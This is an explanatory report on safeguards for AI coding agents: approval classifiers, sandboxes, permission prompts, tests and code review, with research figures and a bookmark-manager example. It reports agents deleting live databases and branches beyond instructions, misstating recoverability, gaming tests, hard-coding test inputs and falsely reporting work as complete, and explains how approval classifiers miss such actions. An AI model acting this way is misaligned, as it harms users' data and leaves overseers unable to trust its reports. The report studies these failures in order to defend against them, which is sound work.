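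Claude Code's approval classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. The harness first applies the standing rules, then allows most reading. It also allows edits in the project folder, which the user can later inspect and undo. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network access, goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision, and the results of tool calls because they could contain hostile text.

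The agent handles a block much like a refused prompt, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of the remaining 720 actions and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

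The last option is no check, which Claude Code calls bypassing permissions and Codex calls full access. According to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in this mode in mid-2026.

| Method | Edit a project file | Delete a remote branch | Change the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user sees the changed lines and decides | The user sees a command with the branch's name and decides | The user sees a command, perhaps without the name of the database |
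| Standing rule | Can allow all edits in the project folder | Can refuse such commands or refer them to the user | Can refuse the database program's commands, including harmless ones |
| Sandbox | The edit works | The command fails without network access | The command fails if the database is on another machine |
| Approval classifier | Claude Code allows it without a review | Should block it unless the user asked for this deletion | Should block it unless the user approved this change |
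| No check | The edit works | The branch is gone | The data changes |

### What can go wrong

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents misbehaved inside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes several of them and distinguishes the causes that a check must handle.

Some of the agents were overeager, like those in Qu and colleagues' scenarios. When one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to change the structure of a production (live) database.

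In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action affects. It may mistake a shared system for a test system, or someone else's branch for its own. In a related case from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to a colleague.

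Hostile instructions, or prompt injections, are text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. None of the incidents Anthropic describes from its log involved prompt injection. Claude Code scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent about them, and the classifier separately evaluates any action that follows. The classifier doesn't need to determine whether the agent was deceived or careless, because sending passwords to a stranger is wrong either way.

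The best-known public case of lost data happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without approval (Fortune, 2025). It also told him, wrongly, that the earlier state could not be restored, but he recovered the data by hand.

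The freeze was evidently an instruction to the model, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a planning-only mode. Separating the databases helps most, because it protects the live data even when a model ignores the user's instructions.

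A similar deletion in April 2026 took a single request. An agent working for the company PocketOS erased a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway, and with it the company's production database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data but then restored it, apparently in full. Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. Such a delay lets a customer undo a mistaken request the next morning, even if every earlier check has failed.

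### How people answer permission prompts

Developers try to concentrate on the risky prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But only 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

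These are self-reports. Anthropic published a direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but weren't told which behavior it measured. They used Claude Code in an environment prepared for the study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

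Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every action had needed approval from both the classifier and these testers, 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Adding the testers would have stopped six more commands and caused hundreds more interruptions.

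Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea that repetition wears down attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who answered 50 or more prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

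The setting probably also made the testers less careful. The code wasn't theirs, they had no data to lose, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. The bookmark owner would have more reason to stop at a command that erases the users' bookmarks. But developers who reject only 3 percent of prompts in their real work get very little practice at refusing.

The test also counted only failures to block actions that should have been blocked, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 89 percent is impressive only if the classifier also lets ordinary work through. Anthropic had measured that separately in March.

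### A comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from 7 on a scale of 10, a level equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic checking.

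This evidence comes from people's own projects, unlike the evidence from the experiment with testers. However, users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not randomised. Someone who works on a production system may prefer to approve actions by hand, and such a session has more potential for serious harm from the start. The users and their tasks may also differ in many other ways that the data don't include.

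How the sessions were selected could also create a difference by itself. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and six in each caused serious harm, both modes would be equally dangerous. But if the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for automatic. Something like this could happen if blocked attempts lead to more flags. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. So the result doesn't suggest that automatic checking is worse in practice, but it can't establish that the classifier more than halves the harm.

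### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block in case of doubt. If it blocks, the same model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published the error rates for each stage:

| Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless actions, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
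| Missed overeager actions, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed attempts to send data to outsiders, among 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable but lets more dangerous actions through. With a 0.4 percent rate of mistaken blocks, a task with 100 tool calls would still have about a one-in-three chance of at least one, if such errors are independent. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a block.

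The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier now runs on a newer model with more detailed rules and may miss fewer actions. OpenAI's Auto-review had a similar rate in April, missing about 10 percent of overeager actions in a synthetic test. OpenAI adds that nobody should rely on the reviewer to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

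In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The user may not have known that a cleanup could involve overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

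According to Anthropic's documentation, the current rules require the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless it also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" should block every push until the user lifts it. But the classifier checks the conversation for the prohibition each time, and compaction may have removed it. A standing rule that blocks the command still works if that happens.

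### When the user never stated the limits

An independent test in November 2026 found much higher error rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches. In one, the user wants to remove leftover files from certain experiments, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too. Across the three products, the automatic checkers approved 54 to 93 percent of actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

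These errors do not seem to come from the checkers' models being too weak. Stronger models from the same companies made no fewer of them in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the number fell only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product counts as a block.

A better explanation is that the checkers didn't know the limits. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence or so about which environment, owner and component the task covered, and submitted the same actions again:

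| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error declined, which is rare, because a stricter checker normally also blocks more harmless actions. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Qu and colleagues had found a smaller effect in their tests of overeager agents.

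The first and third columns overstate the danger in daily work because the benchmark makes its requests ambiguous on purpose. A human reviewer who had only the same request couldn't have known the rules either. The stated limits were complete because they came from the answer key, while a real user will forget some. When a request named its target directly, the agents almost never went beyond it. So writing "delete the branch `old-search`" does more for safety than writing "clean up old branches" and relying on the checker.

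The remaining errors show that a checker can mistake a small risk for permission. Codex's checker separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. When the limits were stated, it blocked all 46 forbidden actions that it rated unauthorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated unauthorised and medium-risk. Its stated reasons were mostly that the action was reversible or small. Deleting a colleague's temporary files, for example, may do little damage, but the user still has no right to order it.

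### Keeping live systems out of reach

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues for isolating the agent rather than having a model judge its actions, because a sandbox applies the same limits to files and network connections every time, while a model may answer the same question differently. Yang and colleagues found this inconsistency when they put the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's checker three times, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

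After Anthropic published its August study, Willison accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he worries more about hostile instructions than accidents. He would rather run agents without access to tools or data that could cause harm.

To address concerns about hostile instructions, Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checking, while 5.8 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The test provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without any checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show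 how well attacks designed for the newer ones would work. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

Isolation can't protect against every risk, because some tasks require the access that makes them dangerous. For example, the `deleted_at` column eventually has to be added to the live database. Anthropic still advises having a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

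The company's own study found that people refuse only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but the testers had to spot one bad command among dozens of routine ones, in a setting where mistakes had no consequences. A prompt that appears once a week, names the live database and describes the effect requires a different kind of attention. Nobody has measured how well people do under those conditions, although the decline from 17 to 5 percent suggests that rarity helps.

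For the bookmark manager, the owner could give the agent a test copy of the database and keep the live database's password out of its environment. The agent can then try out the new column, and even destroy the copy, without harming users. When the change is ready, the owner backs up the live database, reads the script and runs it themselves. If the agent has to run the script, a standing rule can require an approval prompt for that command. Claude Code shows the prompt even when the classifier handles everything else.

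### What the main products do by default

Products differ in who decides once an action leaves the safe area. Claude Code now uses the classifier by default in interactive sessions on every plan. Codex asks the user by default, and according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), desktop app users have to enable the Auto-review and full access modes before using them. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a combination of standing rules, a sandbox and a classifier, which became Cursor's default in May 2026. GitHub Copilot shows confirmation dialogs where its settings require them, according to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*.

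| Product | What runs without a review | Who decides about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most reading, and edits in the project folder | The classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Reading, edits and routine commands inside the sandbox | The user |
| Cursor | Calls on the user's list of allowed actions, and commands inside the sandbox | The classifier, then the user if the agent still wants to proceed |
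| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Whatever the settings approve | The user |

The tools would therefore treat the bookmark agent's three actions differently. Claude Code and Codex let it edit `search.py` without asking. For the remote branch, Codex has to ask the user for network access, while Claude Code and Cursor leave the decision to a model, at least at first. Cursor also has separate settings that stop the agent from deleting files automatically, even when its mode would allow it.

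These defaults apply to agents on the user's own computer. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on a dedicated machine. That protects the user's files, but an agent can still damage a remote branch or a live database if the user has given that machine the passwords and access rights to change it.

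## Automatic checks and what they miss

An agent can stay within its permissions and still write code that doesn't work, so other checks examine the code itself. Some run seconds after an edit, while others run when the change is nearly finished.

### Six checks on recoverable delete

The table lists six checks on the bookmark feature in the order they usually run. Each row gives a fault that the checks above it would probably miss.

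| Check | What it receives | A fault it catches | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax diagnostics | The file the agent has just edited | `store.py` uses the current date but doesn't import the library that supplies it | Adds the import |
| Type check | All the code, without running it | `restore_bookmark()` can return nothing, but `api.py` always treats the result as a bookmark | Handles the empty case |
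| New test | The changed code and the agent's idea of the right result | `restore_bookmark()` looks for the bookmark with `find_bookmarks()`, which now leaves out deleted ones | Looks it up another way |
| Existing tests | The changed code and earlier programmers' ideas of the right result | The front page no longer shows the newest bookmark first | Restores the sorting |
| Run of the whole program | The application with a test database | The Restore button sends its request to an address the server doesn't have | Corrects the address |
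| Review by a second agent | The diff, and often the request and the repository | The tag page hides deleted bookmarks, but the number beside the tag still counts them | Corrects the count or disputes the comment |

Syntax diagnostics take very little time. In Fan and colleagues' harness, a program such as ruff checks each Python file right after an edit, and the harness attaches the findings to the result of that edit. The model can then add a missing import before it uses a turn to run the tests. A type check takes longer but covers the connections between files. The Waypoint implementation that lacked the planned web and mobile changes passed every ticket test but failed the type check.

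A new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Suppose an agent adds a way to restore deleted bookmarks, then writes a test that deletes a bookmark and checks that search no longer finds it. This test passes on the old code too, because the old Delete button erased the row. It can catch later mistakes in search, but it can't show that the agent has added anything. A test that deletes a bookmark and then restores it fails on the old code.

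When an existing test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. If the front page has lost its sorting, the code is wrong. But if an old test requires the Delete button to remove the database row, and the approved plan changes that behavior, the agent has to update the test. An agent allowed to edit tests can also get rid of a failure by weakening a correct test.

Suppose the agent repairs all six faults and every check now passes. The application still doesn't erase deleted data within 30 days, which the company promised to do. Nobody wrote the promise down, so neither the tests nor the reviewer can check the program against it.

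### When code and test share a mistake

A test's expected result is what the person or agent who wrote it thought was correct. If they were wrong, code with the same mistake can pass. This happens easily when one agent writes both the code and the test.

Imagine that the owner remembers the promise and asks the agent to erase deleted bookmarks after 30 days. The agent counts the 30 days from when the user saved the bookmark, not from when the user deleted it. In simplified form, its work looks like this:

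```
erase_expired(today):
    for each deleted bookmark:
        if it was saved more than 30 days before today:
            erase it for good

test_erase_expired:
    save a bookmark on 1 March
    delete it on 10 April
    run erase_expired(10 April)
    the bookmark must be gone
```

The test passes, and it would have failed on the old code, as a new test should. But a user who accidentally deletes an old bookmark can now lose it the same day, which is the problem the feature was meant to solve.

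*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine current models on 69 long projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's own earlier code. The agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, even though the official standard in its workspace gave the opposite order.

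The successful runs differed from the failed ones mainly in what they compared their work with. In a task involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run used a conformance suite written by other people and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested only against one existing program. In another task, an agent moved an old application to newer software and compared the new version's behavior with the original's. The agent noticed that an unrequested upgrade had changed how the application handled two requests, and reverted the upgrade. The bookmark owner could provide a similar outside reference by writing down an example before the work starts, such as "a bookmark saved in March and deleted today can still be restored tomorrow."

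Many of the tests that agents write check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2 percent had no explicit check of the result or only a weak one. Some of these changes may have only adjusted test data, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five tests are useless. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran the tests that came with agents' performance fixes, which are meant to make programs faster. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

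Even a good test covers only the behavior its author had in mind. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 303 bugs to fix, each with an extra condition derived from real code reviews. One condition required an error message to name the data type that the program couldn't handle. Others concerned things like compatibility with existing programs. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (about a third) broke the extra condition, even though the agents had received it in writing.

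Security flaws are easy to miss for the same reason. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study that tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks, each targeting a particular security flaw. The models' code worked in 83 to 95 percent of cases, but it both worked and avoided the flaw in only 24 to 36 percent. The security company Checkmarx funded the study and says it did not influence the tests or the conclusions.

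### Test results and maintainers' decisions

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

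Maintainers can disagree about a good change, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, and METR used that rate as the baseline. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, for example, the model scored 50 percent. With this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

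The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as stylistic ones.

All five models in the comparison came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and current ones may do much better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. Scores on the automatic tests also rose about 10 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but this trend is weak and shrinks to an insignificant 4 points when only models that led the field at release are included.

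*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers helped write 150 tasks for projects they look after, and specified which faults would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any such fault scores zero, and the rest lose points for smaller faults. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. Newer models have since appeared. Cognition, which made the benchmark, also makes the coding agent Devin.

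One of its tasks asks for a function that prints warnings, for use throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the first line of a long warning with the new function and the remaining lines directly to the same output. Users would see the correct text, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

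FrontierCode also includes two checks that ordinary projects could adopt. It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. It can also limit which files a change touches and how many lines it adds.

In SWE-CoWork, a more recent benchmark that includes current models, agents received 101 assignments in a simulated software company where requirements were scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflicted. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63 percent of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. Completing an assignment is a much stricter standard than passing individual tests, so some of this gap would exist even with perfect tests.

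Tests can also fail good work, as some did in SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI, one reason is that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check that particular change, so the tests may fail an equally valid solution. An agent facing such a test has to copy an arbitrary detail or argue that the test is wrong.

Some faults get through both tests and review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents. The odds that one would need a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. When they were merged, the agent pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as those that didn't.

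### Passing tests without solving the task

When an agent treats passing the tests as its goal, it may find ways to pass that don't solve the user's problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see tests of single features, but not tests that combined them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests joined two tables or grouped rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

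Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. One agent wrote a "compiler" that used a 2,900-line table to recognise the visible test inputs instead of translating programs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how often agents exploit the tests on purpose, since an agent may try to make the features work together and fail. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that avoids this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating the specification.

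The simplest countermeasures help only somewhat. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* also had agents set up software with missing components. Telling them not to replace these with fakes reduced the behavior but didn't stop it. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other AI agents and tried giving them more example cases, an instruction to test and more time per case. These changes shifted the scores, but results on unseen cases stayed low. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, but extra rounds of work didn't reliably close them and sometimes made the worst cases worse.

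Limiting what the agent can see and change is more dependable. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, a separate environment rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and usually tests it on cases the agent hasn't seen. The agent's code can't read the expected answers or change the score. A company could similarly keep a few acceptance tests outside the repository and run them on its own server.

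Checking the finished code doesn't show how the agent produced it. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent finds the original fix for a bug and copies it. The code may be good, but it doesn't show that the agent can solve such problems. The benchmark version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* addresses this by giving a score of zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

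### False reports of completion

An agent usually ends its work with a message describing what it did. In Multi-step SWE, 52 percent of failed steps ended with a message that called the step complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26 percent, the agent named specific problems and stopped anyway. Agents were rarely short of time, since only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

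The table shows how much a report of completion without stated problems tells the user about three of the models:

| Model | Failure rate, all steps | Failure rate after such a report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

A user learns something from such a report by Claude Opus 5.5 but almost nothing from one by Grok 4.7. Many false reports were probably honest mistakes, because each step took hours of work and a single hidden failure counted against it. In other cases, the agent had seen evidence of a fault and dismissed it. In one run, a type check flagged 11 methods, and Claude Fable 5.1 judged them acceptable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program produced an invalid number where the documentation required zero, and stopped with more than three hours left.

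In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an easy point, whether they had read the files they were asked to review. They gave 12 models tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service, and checked the trajectories to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it.

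In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Across models, that share ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

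Requiring the agents to use subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to report gaps accurately. Training hasn't solved the problem either. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of incomplete runs.

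The rates would probably be lower in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues chose reviews that require thorough reading after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The harness already has the information needed to correct many of these reports, and could attach a list of the files the agent opened and the tests it ran.

### Review by a second agent

A reviewer agent can also overlook files and misreport its work. Researchers test reviewer agents on changes with known bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 review tasks and let the agents explore each repository in a sandbox. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2 percent of those they discovered only afterwards. A bug counted as found only if it appeared in the agent's top five comments. The agents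 did worse on large changes and on those that mixed different kinds of work.

The share of faults found varies widely with the reviewer and the type of fault. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 tasks built from changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found only about a third of known defects, but two of the three kinds of reviewer it tested couldn't run code or use tools.

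Finding more defects doesn't make an automated reviewer useful if it also rejects good code. A reviewer can also make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In CR-Bench-v2, 78.0 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found 8.1 percent of the known defects.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code and reject correct code. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, paired so that the same model had written both for the same request. Seven of the reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong implementations than for correct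 ones. Guessing would produce a difference of 0 points, and perfect review would produce 100.

These reviewers probably did so much worse than the best bug finders because the wrong code rested on false assumptions. Such code can look sound to a reader who doesn't know an assumption is false. A reviewer of the bookmark manager might check every line of `erase_expired()` and still have no reason to think the 30 days should start at deletion.

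In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers for most changes, but acknowledges that a writer and reviewer from the same family of models may miss the same problems. One of his remedies is to have several independent agents review a change and require all of them to agree. If three strict reviewers each reject half of all correct changes, and their errors are independent, all three will approve only one correct change in eight. Three lenient reviewers that each accept 85 percent of wrong changes would together accept 61 percent if their errors are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same problems.

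A different model can help, depending on who wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) let one model write a solution and then had a reviewer revise it before submission. The reviewer could see the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. When GPT-5.5 in Codex wrote the draft, the results were:

| Reviewer | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 itself | 84.5% |
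| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having any second look, and using the other model for it added about 5 points. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the draft, review didn't help. Reviews helped when they corrected a small flaw in a sound solution and did harm when they replaced a working solution with one that failed. These were programming-contest problems, so the results may not apply to changes in a large repository.

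There is less reliable evidence on whether the reviewer needs a fresh session. A fresh session keeps the writer's earlier reasoning out of the reviewer's context, but it also removes information that might help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) is designed to separate these effects by comparing reviews in the original session, repeated reviews in that session, and reviews in fresh sessions with and without the writer's instructions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds reviewers from other models to the same comparison. However, its 360 reviews by the original model have no raw output on file, and in several runs all 30 result files have the same timestamp, so other researchers can't properly check that part.

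Even when the reviewer starts in a fresh session, the writer can influence it through the description of the change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found cases in which reviewers trusted misleading descriptions. The orchestrator in Abdo and Brom's workflow influenced reviewers in a similar way, by adding its own claims to review requests. It is safer to give the reviewer the original request and the approved acceptance criteria. If the bookmark agent writes that deleted bookmarks are hidden everywhere, a reviewer with criterion C1 can load the tag pages and check.

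## Human review of the finished change

Once the automatic checks pass, the bookmark feature goes to a colleague as a pull request. The reviewer receives the diff, a description that the agent usually wrote, the test results and any comments from automated reviewers. They can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. Many teams block merges without at least one approval, which makes this review the last chance for a person to stop a bad change before it joins the main version.

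### What a reviewer can judge

A careful reader can learn a lot from a diff about the lines it contains, such as whether a new test would ever fail. But the diff leaves out the tag pages, so the reviewer has to remember that they exist.

Reviewers sometimes supply this kind of knowledge. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named an existing part of the project outside the change. In one case, an agent edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed to a function in another file that people used more often for the same job. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request. The true share is probably higher, because the search misses many references.

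A large diff is much harder to judge than the plan behind it. The bookmark plan has five steps, and a reviewer only has to decide whether they make sense. To review the diff, they have to work out which step each edit belongs to, check that the code does what the step requires, and keep track of how edits in different files affect each other. Review tools typically list files by name, so the order doesn't help reviewers follow the change. Objections to the design also come late, since the code already exists.

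Agents have made this problem more common. One developer in a study cited by *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) saw a week's commits grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. Nearly half of those who answered the question said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Sixty percent ran into this more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 percent less often. Respondents also tended to say that pull request authors now discussed the design with them less in advance, which leaves more of it to settle during review.

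One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the code had been checked in.

An engineering manager in the same study asks the team to submit the plan with the code. With the plan, someone reviewing the bookmark change could check each page against criterion C1, that no ordinary view shows a deleted bookmark. In the survey, 26 percent of respondents named giving reviewers more context about the author's intent as one of the two most helpful measures. Only expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it ranked higher, at 27 percent. These are opinions, and the study didn't test whether either measure catches more faults.

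### Other purposes of review

Many review comments are about something other than defects. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, cite a 2013 analysis of 570 review comments at Microsoft, of which 14 percent concerned defects and 29 percent suggested code improvements. Reviews also spread knowledge of the system. Someone who has reviewed the bookmark feature knows that deleted bookmarks stay in the table, and will remember to filter them out when adding a page next year.

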